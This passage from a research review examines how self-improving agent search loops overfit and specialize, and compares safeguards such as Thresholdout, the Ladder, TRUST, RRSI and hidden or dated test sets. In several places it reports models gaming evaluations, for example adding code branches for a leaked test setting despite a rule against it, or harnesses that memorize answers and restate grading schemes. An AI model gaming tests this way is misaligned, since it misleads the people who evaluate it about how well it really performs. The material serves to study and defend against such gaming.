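The improving part had acquired a record of past scores and a memory of what earlier changes had achieved, which are useful in any search. But this search chose its winners using grading examples, so the result shows only that a search procedure can transfer, which doesn't establish that a finished agent can. The advantage also seems to lie more in early progress than in the final score. After 200 rounds in which HyperAgents could edit everything, runs from transferred programs reached 0.64 and runs from the original program reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant.

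### From legal work to other office work

Xia and colleagues separate overfitting to the search tasks from specialization more clearly, because they keep the model fixed and include unseen tasks from the original benchmark. They ran four methods (Meta-Harness, AHE, TTHE and HarnessX) from the same starting harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 and the same number of candidates. Each method searched on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark covering 25 areas of legal practice. They tested the resulting harnesses on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three other workplace benchmarks: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

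The table gives each method's gains over the starting harness, then splits the lost gain as before.

| Method | Search tasks (G_S) | Unseen legal tasks (G_P) | Other benchmarks (G_Q) | Overfitting to items (G_S − G_P) | Specialization (G_P − G_Q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
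| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Average | +2.3 | +2.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

On average, the four methods kept nearly all of their gain on new legal tasks but lost all of it elsewhere. Specialization accounts for about 90% of the loss. Testing only on unseen Harvey LAB tasks would have made all four methods appear to generalize.

TTHE scored 0.8 to 2.5 points below the starting harness on all three other benchmarks. AHE gained 1.2 points on JobBench but lost 1.6 on GDPval and 1.1 on APEX-Agents. AHE's harness also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per legal task as the starting harness, so a user could pay more for slightly worse work.

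A lack of room for improvement can't explain the result. The starting harness scored below 50 on each of the three benchmarks, and Xia and colleagues' own method, which restricts what the loop may propose and accept, gained about 4 points on them.

The gains are small enough for noise to matter, and the four rows are not fully independent because they all subtract the same starting scores. If the starting harness scored one point too high by chance on the other benchmarks, every G_Q in the table is one point too low. An error of that size would not reverse the pattern, but it would turn the average loss into a small gain. Like the face-recognition test of a searched network, the experiment also lacks randomly chosen designs for comparison, so the table shows how specialized the harnesses are but not how much of that specialization the search caused.

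### Five levels of transfer

In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in smaller steps, using six games that can generate new instances. Farm and Combat test planning, Sweepmine and Hero test reasoning, and a Minecraft task (MC) and the maze game Astray test exploration. They evolved agents on each game with three methods. ACE edits a written playbook, AHE edits prompts, tools and code, and HyperAgents can edit its whole program. Xu and colleagues tested the 18 pairings of method and game at up to five levels.

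| Level | Test tasks | Pairings that improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Tasks already met during the search | 10 of 18 |
| 1 | New instances at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| 2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| 3 | Another game testing the same ability | 9 of 18 |
| 4 | A game testing a different ability | 5 of 8 (HyperAgents only) |

The agents improved less often on repeated tasks (level 0) than on new ones (levels 1 to 4). This is weak evidence that they forgot anything, because level 0 compares versions of the agent partway through the search, while levels 1 to 4 compare the starting agent with the final one.

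Most gains persisted on harder instances, and those in Combat were very large. On hard Combat instances, HyperAgents raised its score from 0.233 to 1.314 and AHE from 0.301 to 1.196, where a score of 1 matches a plan found by a conventional search program. Combat shows the player's cards and the enemy's moves in advance, and both methods wrote solvers that compare battle plans by calculation, which can also work on longer battles. ACE could only add written advice, in this case to compare plans by remaining health, and its score rose from 0.227 to 0.385.

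On a different game testing the same ability, nine pairings improved, seven got worse and two were unchanged, which is close to what chance would give. The direction of transfer mattered as much as the method. All three methods did better on Sweepmine after evolving on Hero, but slightly worse on Hero after evolving on Sweepmine. Their starting scores on Hero were about 0.1, so they could not have fallen far.

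At level 4, HyperAgents sometimes scored higher on a game after evolving on a different game than after evolving on the game itself. This was easier to do in Hero, because evolving on Hero had lowered HyperAgents' score there from 0.100 to 0.085.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model label the 915 edits that survived in the final agents. It labelled 36.5% of HyperAgents' edits as useful beyond one game, compared with 14.2% for ACE and 7.8% for AHE. Yet at level 3 HyperAgents improved in only two of six cases, compared with four for ACE and three for AHE. Labelling an edit as generally useful does not seem to reliably predict transfer, though six games are too few to rank the methods.

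The choice of search tasks had a clearer effect. HyperAgents started at 0.597 on medium Combat instances and 0.233 on hard ones. The table shows its final scores after four kinds of search.

| Search tasks | Medium Combat | Hard Combat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One medium instance, repeated | 0.772 | 0.507 |
| Varied medium instances | 1.433 | 1.314 |
| Mixed difficulty | 1.388 | 1.195 |
| Increasing difficulty | 1.332 | 1.080 |

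Repeating one instance during the search produced much smaller gains on new instances, as expected if the agents had overfitted to the repeated one. More surprisingly, adding harder instances to the search did not improve results on hard test instances. On hard Hero instances, searching on varied medium instances also worked best, but every score was below 0.1.

### An index that depends on the starting score

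To compare games with different scales, Xu and colleagues report how much of the gap between the starting score and a reference score each agent closed:

index = (s_a − s_b)/(s_r − s_b)

Here s_b is the score before evolution, s_a is the score afterwards, and s_r is the reference. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 with a reference of 1 gives 0.4/0.8, or 50%. The measure is sensible when the agent starts well below the reference, but when it starts close to the reference, the denominator is tiny and a trivial change in score produces a large percentage.

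| Case | Before | After | Change in score | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyperAgents on Hero, new instances | 0.100 | 0.085 | −0.015 | −1.7% |
| AHE on Farm, new instances | 1.105 | 1.080 | −0.025 | −33.8% |
| AHE on MC, repeated tasks | 0.903 | 0.728 | −0.175 | −179.4% |
| AHE on MC, harder instances | 1.000 | 0.600 | −0.400 | Undefined |

AHE's score drops by about 2% on Farm and HyperAgents' drops by 15% on Hero, but the index makes the Farm result look 20 times worse. AHE's drop on the harder MC instances is the largest drop in score across levels 0 to 3, but it has no index because the starting score equals the reference, so an average of the available indices would leave it out.

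Noise grows in the same way. If the reference is 0.05 above the starting score, an error of 0.02 in the final score moves the index by 40 points. If the starting score is above the reference, the sign reverses and an improvement counts as a loss. Gains usually stop near 100% while losses have no limit, so one bad result with a starting score near the reference can outweigh several good ones in an average.

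The index also depends on the choice of reference score. The figures for new Farm instances imply a reference of about 1.179, HyperAgents' own final score, so its index of 100% there means only that it did best in the comparison, not that it reached an independent optimum. The raw scores avoid all these problems but make different games harder to compare.

### From one kind of household task to many

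Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *ADIAS*. Their method keeps a running list of recurring failures, with the evidence for each, the repairs already tried and whether the failure has come back. Each round, it uses the list to choose which earlier agent to continue from and edits at most three parts of that agent's harness.

They tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household work. Every method searched only on tasks that involve finding an object, cleaning it and putting it somewhere. They then tested the agents on 30 new tasks of that kind and on ALFWorld's official set of 134 tasks, which covers all its task types.

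| Agent | New clean-and-place tasks (%) | All task types (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-designed | 76.7 | 70.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 83.3 | 59.7 |
| HyperAgents | 83.3 | 69.4 |
| AHE | 60.0 | 78.4 |
| ADIAS | 86.7 | 94.0 |

Jiang and colleagues do not give the starting agent's scores, so readers cannot calculate ADIAS's gain over it on either set. The human-designed agent is the closest substitute, since no search tuned it to cleaning tasks. ADIAS's lead over the human-designed agent grew from 10 points on the cleaning tasks to 23 on the other set. Meta-Harness went from 7 points ahead of that agent to 11 behind, which looks like specialization, although the 7-point lead was a difference of only two tasks out of 30.

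Over three complete searches, ADIAS averaged 93.3% on the official set with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so its result does not depend on one lucky search. Meta-Harness averaged 54.7% with a standard deviation of 19.2 points, so another run might have changed its score in the table considerably.

The shift is fairly mild, since the simulator, commands and scoring stay the same and most household tasks involve finding and moving objects. Before its search began, ADIAS also looked up public information about the benchmark, including common failures and useful strategies. Jiang and colleagues excluded answers and solutions to particular tasks, but general advice about ALFWorld could easily cover the other task types. Without this step, the agent scored 82.8% on the official set, which is still higher than the other methods, but its lead over AHE shrank from about 16 points to about 4.

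### Adapting the harness during use

An agent facing unfamiliar tasks can revise its harness while working on each one, rather than rely on a fixed design. Wang and colleagues tested agents that did this in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where an agent must work out each game's rules and goal by playing it. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

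Every agent in the main comparison had 2,000 actions per game. The first version had a fixed harness, so the model could learn from its earlier attempts but not change its tools or stored instructions. The second could also update its memory during play, and the third could do that and write new skills, tools and automatic checks.

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
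| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (fixed harness) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Whole harness | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The starting harness was already strong, so these gains did not come from fixing obvious flaws. The agents wrote tools for jobs such as comparing two screens or marking routes. With Claude Opus 4.8, full adaptation raised the score in 19 of the 25 games, left two unchanged and lowered four. In one game the score rose from 0.6 to 100, and in another it fell from 18.5 to 3.6. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs for these games, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single games.

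The gains were smaller on EdgeBench, where agents spent 12 hours on each of five complex games. Adaptation raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Most of GPT-5.4's gain came from one theme-park game.

If an agent adapts its harness to one game and then discards it, overfitting to that game is harmless, though it would be a serious fault in a design meant for reuse. But the agent has to run a new search for every task, and it needs frequent, reliable feedback while it works. Games provide this feedback through levels and scores. On Terminal-Bench, where the agent got at most a test result after each attempt, rewriting the harness for each task did slightly worse than the better of two retry methods. Many office tasks provide even less feedback, because nobody grades the work until it is finished.

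## Held-out data and acceptance rules during search

A search loop can guard against overfitting by holding out some tasks, requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change, or restricting which changes are allowed. The first two reduce overfitting to the specific tasks in the search set but do little about distribution shift, because the tasks they rely on usually come from the same source as that set. In the one experiment that compares searches with and without restrictions, restricting the changes improved performance on other benchmarks.

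### Choosing the final design on a validation set

The simplest safeguard is to choose among the best designs after the search ends, using tasks that played no part in it. Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*. Constraint models are formal descriptions of problems, such as scheduling flights or loading ships, that a general-purpose solver can then solve. The solver may take much longer on one correct model of a problem than on another. In each run, a language model made 100 attempts to rewrite a working model so that the solver would finish faster.

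For each of eight problems, the researchers chose 8 search instances, 8 validation instances and 16 held-out instances, with a similar spread of difficulty. The loop then worked like this:

1. It timed each new model on the search instances and checked its answers.
2. Whenever a correct model beat the best total time so far, the loop added it to a shortlist.
3. After the last round, it timed the shortlisted models and the original on the validation instances.
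4. It returned the fastest, which could be the original.

Michailidis and colleagues compared ten search strategies that differed mainly in which earlier attempts the language model could see. All ten achieved a higher average speed-up on held-out instances when validation chose the final model than when the loop returned the model that was fastest on the search instances. With validation, the averages ranged from 1.55 to 2.26 times the original speed.

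Of the 240 runs, 67 returned the original model and 173 returned a new one that was faster on the validation instances. Of these new models, 144 were also faster on the held-out instances and 29 (17%) were not.

Some of the benefit came from being able to fall back on the original. On the covering arrays problem, the search instances were small, and many models that were fast on them ran out of time on the larger validation instances. But validation did not prevent a mistake in all 67 fallbacks. On a block-design problem, only 19 of 3,000 proposals finished with correct answers, so most runs had nothing to validate.

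The largest speed-up, about 251 times, came from a covering-array model that fixes part of the answer in advance, so it can find only some of the valid solutions. Every answer it returned was correct, but instances from one source can't show whether it would miss every solution to a different kind of instance.

### How a validation set wears out

Michailidis and colleagues used the validation set once per run and never showed the result to the language model. Many search loops instead use a validation set in every round to decide whether to keep a change, which gradually turns it into another search set.

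Suppose each edit changes the result on 8% of tasks and is as likely to fix a task as to break one. On 50 validation tasks, each edit will change about four results, and some edits will fix three tasks and break one by chance. If the loop keeps every edit that raises the validation score, that score will rise by about 1.5 points per round on average. After ten rounds it will be about 15 points too high, assuming the edits' effects add up, and the design will be no better on new tasks.

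Rounding reported scores helps only if the rounding is coarse. Blum and Hardt show that their attack on contest leaderboards, which combines random guesses, still works when the rounding error is as large as 1/√n for n test items. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places at the time, so its rounding would not have stopped the attack on test sets of up to ten billion items.

### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a method for answering many questions about a validation set while revealing little about its contents. In a search loop, each question would be about a candidate's average score. The user sets a threshold, a noise level and a limit on how many times the method may reveal a validation result.

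1. Compute the candidate's average score on the search set and on the validation set.
2. Compare the difference between the two with the threshold, after adding random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, return the search-set score.
4. If it is larger, return the validation score with fresh noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 4 points, the proposer would usually receive a score of 78% for a candidate that scores 78% on the search set and 76% on the validation set. For a candidate that scores 85% and 76%, it would usually receive a score close to 76%, which uses one unit of budget. The proposer therefore receives details of the validation results mainly when a candidate has overfitted.

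The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means no single validation task influences them much. The guarantee holds for any proposer, including one with full access to the search set. Its proof separately bounds how far the answer is from the validation average and how far the validation average is from the true average.

The validation set must grow with the budget, but only logarithmically with the total number of questions, so candidates that don't overfit add little to the required size. The method still works best with large validation sets. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 percentage points, and noise large enough to hide the result on one task would also hide most real improvements.

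### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and adds no noise. If a candidate's score exceeds the last reported score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the step and reports the result. Otherwise it repeats the last reported score. The invented run below uses a step of 5 points.

| Round | Candidate's score | Score needed | Reported score |
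| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61 | – | 60 |
| 2 | 64 | above 65 | 60 |
| 3 | 58 | above 65 | 60 |
| 4 | 67 | above 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 69 | above 70 | 65 |
| 6 | 72 | above 70 | 70 |

A loop that accepts any candidate with a higher score would keep every candidate here except the third. A loop that accepts a candidate only when the Ladder reports a new score would keep those from rounds 1, 4 and 6. Its proposer would receive the same score for the second and third candidates, even though the second did better.

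If the reported score rises in steps of 5 points, it can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100, however many candidates the loop tries. Dwork and colleagues note that the Ladder's guarantee is based on how short a description of its whole record of answers can be.

After the Ladder has scored k candidates on n tasks, the error in its best reported score is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). With ordinary score reporting, the worst-case error grows as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √((ln k)/n). If the constant in the Ladder's bound were 1, the bound for 60 candidates would be 11 points on 10,000 tasks but 46 points on 89 tasks, so it guarantees very little on a typical agent benchmark.

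A second version of the Ladder calculates the margin from the task results. It compares the candidate with the incumbent task by task and requires an average gain of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. On 100 tasks, a candidate that solves eight tasks the incumbent failed, but fails four the incumbent solved, gains 4 points and passes because the margin is about 3.5 points. If it instead solves 14 new tasks and fails ten, it still gains 4 points but is rejected because the margin rises to about 4.9.

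This margin is one standard error, and an equally good candidate will exceed it by luck about one time in six. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because it makes no correction for repeated use. In the 50-task example above, the test would only slow the false rise in the score, from about 1.5 points per round to a little under 1.

The Ladder withstood Blum and Hardt's own attack in a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, where its error stayed within the range expected from chance. But the attack starts with independent random guesses, which beat the best score so far less and less often. A search loop usually edits the current best candidate, so each new candidate inherits the tasks that earlier edits happened to fix and doesn't need to get lucky on them again.

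Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality contest. In the top ten, it swapped two places in the private ranking and reordered three in the public one. It therefore did no noticeable harm, though this contest had little overfitting to prevent.

### TRUST: limiting the share of harmful updates

Gao and colleagues call their acceptance rule TRUST. It limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted updates that are truly worse than the incumbent by at least a set tolerance. In their main experiments, the limit is 30% and the tolerance is 10 points. This is less strict than limiting the chance of accepting any such update, because it allows an occasional bad update among many good ones.

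#### The evidence for an update

TRUST measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each validation task that the candidate is not worse than the tolerance allows. After each task, it multiplies the stake by

1 + η(Y − u)/u

On a pass-or-fail task, Y is 1 if the candidate passes and the incumbent fails, 0.5 if their results are the same, and 0 if the candidate fails and the incumbent passes. The value of u is 0.45, the average Y for a candidate exactly 10 points worse than the incumbent, and η is the fraction of the stake that TRUST bets. If the candidate is at least 10 points worse, the bets lose or break even on average, so the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

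By default, a 30-round search divides the 30% limit equally, so each round gets 1%. TRUST multiplies that share by one plus the number of updates already accepted. The first acceptance therefore requires the stake to reach 100, but after three acceptances it only has to reach 25. A language model can raise or lower a round's share before seeing the new results, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

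Gao and colleagues test each candidate on up to 40 tasks and average the evidence from four values of η between 0.10 and 0.75. With those settings, four possible sets of first-round results would give the following evidence.

| Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Tasks unchanged | Measured gain (points) | Evidence after 40 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 35 | 12.5 | 128 |
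| 8 | 2 | 30 | 15 | 49 |
| 10 | 2 | 28 | 20 | 137 |

The candidate that gained 15 points would fail unless its evidence reached 100 before the broken tasks came up. Broken tasks count heavily, and an early update usually needs a very large gain to pass.

#### The correction for reused tasks

Each round draws its 40 tasks from a pool of 200, so later rounds mostly reuse tasks. TRUST raises u from 0.45 towards 0.46 as reuse becomes more likely. In effect, this allows for a bias of up to 2 points in favour of an inferior candidate on reused tasks. The guarantee holds only if the real bias is no larger, and Gao and colleagues leave open how to estimate it from data.

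The assumption could fail early in a search. One update to their harness can store up to three solved cases in memory. In the second round, the loop has used only 40 tasks, so three stored answers could raise the score on reused tasks by as much as 7.5 points. Once the loop has used all 200 tasks, the same update could add at most 1.5 points. Gao and colleagues' stress test, in which a harness memorized the answers to 20 fixed questions, shows how large this bias can become on a small pool.

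#### Comparison with other rules

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with four other rules on three benchmarks (HotpotQA, DROP and APPS) and two backbone models, with five runs of each combination. PACE tests every candidate separately and allows a 5% chance of a false acceptance each time. Two versions of SGM limit the chance of any false acceptance during the whole search. The table averages the results over the six combinations. An update counts as helpful if it raised the score on 300 test items.

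| Acceptance rule | Accepted updates that did not help (%) | Helpful candidates accepted (%) | Final gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any higher score | 45.6 | 50.6 | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1 | 8.4 | 22.4 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TRUST | 2.8 | 14.3 | 24.8 |

TRUST ended with a larger gain than PACE in all six combinations, by 0.3 to 5.9 points. The SGM rules had a perfect safety record, but they accepted only three updates across all their runs and so missed nearly all the improvement.

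Compared with the simple rule of accepting any higher score, TRUST cut the share of unhelpful updates from 45.6% to 2.8% but raised the final gain by only about 1.2 points. The simple rule finished ahead in two of the six combinations. Although it accepted many bad updates, it also accepted over three times as large a share of the helpful ones, which made up for much of the damage. TRUST's clearer advantage is stability, which matters to anyone who uses the agent during the search or may stop the search at any time. Its scores fell by at most 0.05 points from an earlier peak on average, compared with 5.0 for the simple rule.

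TRUST could miss 86% of the helpful candidates and still gain so much partly because Gao and colleagues built serious faults into the starting harness, so a few large repairs were enough. Most improvements to a good starting harness would be small, and 40 tasks are rarely enough to confirm small improvements.

The results also depend heavily on the tolerance. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TRUST accepted no updates at a tolerance of zero, gained 4.9 points at a tolerance of 5 points, and gained 11.6 points at a tolerance of 10. At 15, the gain was still 11.6 points, but 58% of the accepted updates did not help. The correction for reuse mattered less at the chosen setting. Without it, the gain was 11.0 points, a difference well within the noise of five runs. A correction five times as large cut the gain to 2.8 points.

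The formal guarantee is much weaker than the observed 2.8%. It allows up to 30% of accepted updates, in expectation, to be at least 10 points worse than the design they replace, and it does not cover smaller losses. The APPS update that made the model stop after checking one example lowered the test score by 8 points, so it would not count as a false evolution.

### RRSI: restricting the changes

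Xia and colleagues' method, RRSI, limits both what the loop proposes and what it accepts, but lets it edit any part of the harness. Its main rules are:

- An edit limit allows an early candidate to combine three or four changes and falls to one by the end of the search. Smaller updates have less room to fit quirks of the search tasks, and make it easier to tell which change worked.
- A language model reads each candidate's code changes before any scoring. It rejects task names, answers and other content specific to the benchmark.
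- A noise margin, measured by running the starting harness repeatedly, sets how far a candidate may score below the best result so far. The margin is 0.4 points for legal work and 1.7 for coding.
- A cost limit requires a gain above the noise margin to justify any extra tokens. In the coding search, a candidate may use 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each additional success in 178 attempts.
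- Pruning marks a component for removal if changes to it have produced no measured gain in the last four or five rounds.

The loop applies a separate test to gains within the noise margin, favoring candidates that save tokens or try a new type of component. In the first coding round, two candidates added similar checks before the agent finished a task. One gained 3.9 points and passed. The loop rejected the other, which gained 1.7 points but used 26% more tokens. In a later round, the loop rejected a candidate that used 14% fewer tokens because it scored 2.8 points lower.

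The noise margin protects more against lucky runs than against overfitting, because it is calculated from repeated runs on the same tasks and doesn't account for changes that happen to suit those tasks.

There is also little direct evidence that screening for benchmark content works. In the coding search, the language model reviewed 38 candidates and rejected one, which had mislabelled the component it changed but had not leaked anything. The rival methods, Meta-Harness and TTHE, did not hard-code task names, so a search for those names would have passed both. But after searching on the legal benchmark, Meta-Harness had added a 730-word working method that restated the grading scheme, and TTHE had accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, of which about 1,000 applied only to marked-up documents.

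RRSI's legal search accepted only four of the 32 candidates it evaluated, and all four act just before the agent finishes. One makes the agent check again that its work is complete and detailed enough. The other three inspect the finished file and list what is missing. These checks can help with almost any task that produces a document.

#### What happened without the limits

Xia and colleagues reran the legal search without the limits on proposals, without the limits on acceptance, and without either. The last column gives the tokens used per attempt at a legal task.

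| Version | Search tasks | Unseen legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Acceptance limits only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Proposal limits only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| RRSI (both) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Of the four evolved harnesses, the one from the search without limits scored highest on the tasks it was evolved on and lowest on the other benchmarks. RRSI showed the opposite pattern. But all four scored within half a point of one another on unseen legal tasks, so the limits mainly reduced specialization to legal work.

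Removing the proposal limits lowered the average score on the other benchmarks by 1.7 points, removing the acceptance limits lowered it by 2.6, and removing both lowered it by 3.3. The experiment removed each group of rules together, so it can't show whether the edit limit, the screening or the cost limit contributed most. Xia and colleagues ran RRSI's search a second time and got almost the same average on these benchmarks, 43.7. They did not repeat the versions with limits removed, so the 0.9-point difference between removing the proposal limits and removing the acceptance limits could easily be noise.

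RRSI's harness uses 55% more tokens than the starting harness, and the extra computation may explain some of its 3.9-point gain on the other benchmarks. It can't explain RRSI's lead over the search without limits, whose harness used far more tokens. Xia and colleagues also tested RRSI on coding and engineering, where its harnesses gained 1.8 and 4.3 points on other benchmarks. Those experiments didn't include a search without limits, so the evidence that the limits themselves improve transfer comes only from office work.

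### What the safeguards cost

With too few tasks, the statistical rules reject most real improvements. The table gives the approximate chance that a candidate passes the Ladder's margin of one standard error, assuming the candidate and the incumbent get different results on a fifth of all tasks.

| Validation tasks | No true improvement (%) | True improvement of 3 points (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
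| 30 | 16 | 26 |
| 200 | 16 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 87 |

With 30 tasks, the rule can barely distinguish a 3-point improvement from none. A stricter margin would accept fewer false improvements but also reject more real ones. Setting aside 30 tasks from a benchmark of 89 also leaves only 59 for the search.

RRSI sets aside no validation tasks. It scored 2.3 points lower than the search without limits on the search tasks, but no lower on unseen legal tasks. The extra effort is mostly in setup, since someone has to measure the noise and choose the cost limits for each kind of work.

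Adding validation tasks from the same source would only make the statistical rules more likely to accept a change that helps on that source but does harm elsewhere. Validation tasks from another source would let the same rules reject some of these changes. But scores on that source would then influence the choice of design, so they would no longer be an independent test of it. A team with three benchmarks could search on one, validate on another, and save the third for a single final test.

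## Hidden, changing and adversarial tests

Besides using validation sets and acceptance rules, a team can change the test itself by hiding parts of it, replacing its tasks regularly, or looking for tasks that the current design fails. Hiding and replacing tasks mostly guard against overfitting to particular items. Tests that change along with the design can make it work on a wider range of tasks, but the evidence so far comes from tasks close to those the search could generate.

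### Removing a leaked setting from the instructions

Three task descriptions in Gallego's audit of GPU programs mistakenly included the setting reserved for the final test, and four winning programs contained a branch written for it. Gallego then ran a controlled experiment in which three models searched each task twice, once with the original description and once with the reserved setting removed. The table shows each winner's speed on the reserved setting as a multiple of the starting program's speed. "Branch" marks winners with special code for that setting.

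| Task | Model | Setting disclosed | Setting removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keccak (hashing) | Opus 4.7 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Keccak (hashing) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.3, branch | 11.0 |
| Keccak (hashing) | GPT-5.5 | 10.5, branch | 10.5 |
| Kyber (encryption) | Opus 4.7 | Wrong answer | 2.29 |
| Kyber (encryption) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Kyber (encryption) | GPT-5.5 | 2.31, branch | 0.68 |
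| WOTS (signatures) | Opus 4.7 | 17.4 | 16.8 |
| WOTS (signatures) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3, branch | 20.3 |
| WOTS (signatures) | GPT-5.5 | 20.9 | 20.8, branch |

All four branches in the "disclosed" column disappeared when the setting was no longer disclosed. The number of winners at least 5% faster than the starting program barely changed, from seven of nine to eight. On Keccak, the reserved setting uses the same core calculation as the measured ones, so general code was fast there without the branch.

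Kyber is different because its reserved setting changes the arithmetic. GPT-5.5's program was 2.31 times as fast as the starting program when the description disclosed the setting, and slower when it didn't. Gallego concludes that disclosing the setting had hidden a failure to generalize. That may be right, but the other two models' Kyber programs failed with the setting disclosed and succeeded without it. Each program came from a single search, so any of these reversals could be luck. The missing branches are firmer evidence because anyone can check the code for them.

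The one new branch shows that hiding a test value is less effective when the model can guess it. On WOTS, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for several output lengths, including the reserved 32 bytes, which its instructions no longer mentioned. That length is standard in SPHINCS+, a published signature scheme. GPT-5.5 tuned every branch, so the program was fast on all of them, but a test on a guessable value partly measures how well the model knows the standards.

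### Rules for choosing a hidden test

Gallego turns these results and the earlier audit into six rules:

- **Check task descriptions for leaks.** A disclosed setting is no longer a held-out one.
- **Test settings that nobody can list in advance.** The models guessed that grid sizes would be powers of two, so grids 192 and 1,536 cells wide exposed programs that special-cased the measured sizes. Changing how the data are distributed works too, because there is no single value for a branch to name.
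- **Don't rely on prohibitions.** The sumcheck task's rule against fixing the setting's value at compile time did not stop Opus 4.7 from adding a branch for the measured value.
- **Measure performance as well as correctness.** Of the nine programs that were fast only in the measured settings, eight gave correct answers on the new setting but ran slower there than the starting program.
- **Run the program as well as scanning its code.** A text search for branches on setting values is cheap, but it would have missed the audit's wrong constant and register overflow.
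- **Report why each failure occurred.** The audit's headline failure rate was 16 out of 53, or 30%. Leaving out the two harmless cases lowers it to 26%. Adding the four programs that passed with a branch for a disclosed setting raises it to 34%.

The rule about settings that cannot be listed has the best support, since it also follows from Gallego's theorem about programs that name particular values. All six rules apply to a test that runs once, after the search. A team that searches again after seeing the result needs a new hidden setting.

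### Dated task collections

Some benchmarks add new tasks at regular intervals. A task can't have guided a search that ended before the task was written, or appeared in training data collected before then. VERSE relied on this when it searched on older software repairs and tested on later releases.

Testing an evolved architecture on new tasks of the same type doesn't show whether it has specialized to that type. The starting design must also run on the new tasks, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

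The other drawback is the work involved. Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, point out that benchmarks like LiveBench, which periodically adds new questions and harder tasks, still depend heavily on people to write and update them. Agent tasks take even more work, because someone has to build a working environment for each one.

### ARC Prize's private sets

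A private test relies on secrecy instead of dates. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs three generations of such tests. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's description of the newest benchmark, divides its games into three sets:

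- The 25 public games are a demonstration that anyone can play or study.
- The 55 semi-private games are for testing commercial models. The foundation must send them to the companies' servers, so some leakage is possible.
- The 55 fully private games are for the foundation's contest, and only a few partners have access to them.

The foundation requires model companies to agree not to retain any test data, and it releases a new benchmark roughly every year, before the old one is too widely exposed. It also bars companies from using the semi-private set for repeated rounds of development. That rule matters most for search loops, because repeated scores can steer a design towards the test tasks even when the tasks are secret.

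Public scores have none of this protection. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. Subtler forms of memorization are harder to rule out. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games. Its experiments withheld the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still recognize the games if they were in its training data. The paper therefore treats its scores as evidence about the public set only.

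#### Reading the gap between public and private scores

A design that has overfitted to public tasks should do worse on private ones, but a lower private score could also mean that the private tasks are harder. The foundation's documents conflict on this point. *ARC-AGI-3*, dated April 2026, describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the foundation's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Under that policy, the foundation accepts a new high score from an outside team only if the team's public and semi-private results are close enough.

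| Benchmark | Harder set, according to the policy | Largest accepted gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 10 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public | 15 |

If the public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder than the hidden ones, an agent that scores equally on both sets may already have overfitted to the public games. Comparing the agent's improvement over the starting design on each set avoids most of this problem.

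The foundation also tracks the gap over time. If it narrows, the semi-private tasks may be leaking. A narrowing gap is ambiguous as well, because the gap has to shrink as systems approach 100% on both sets.

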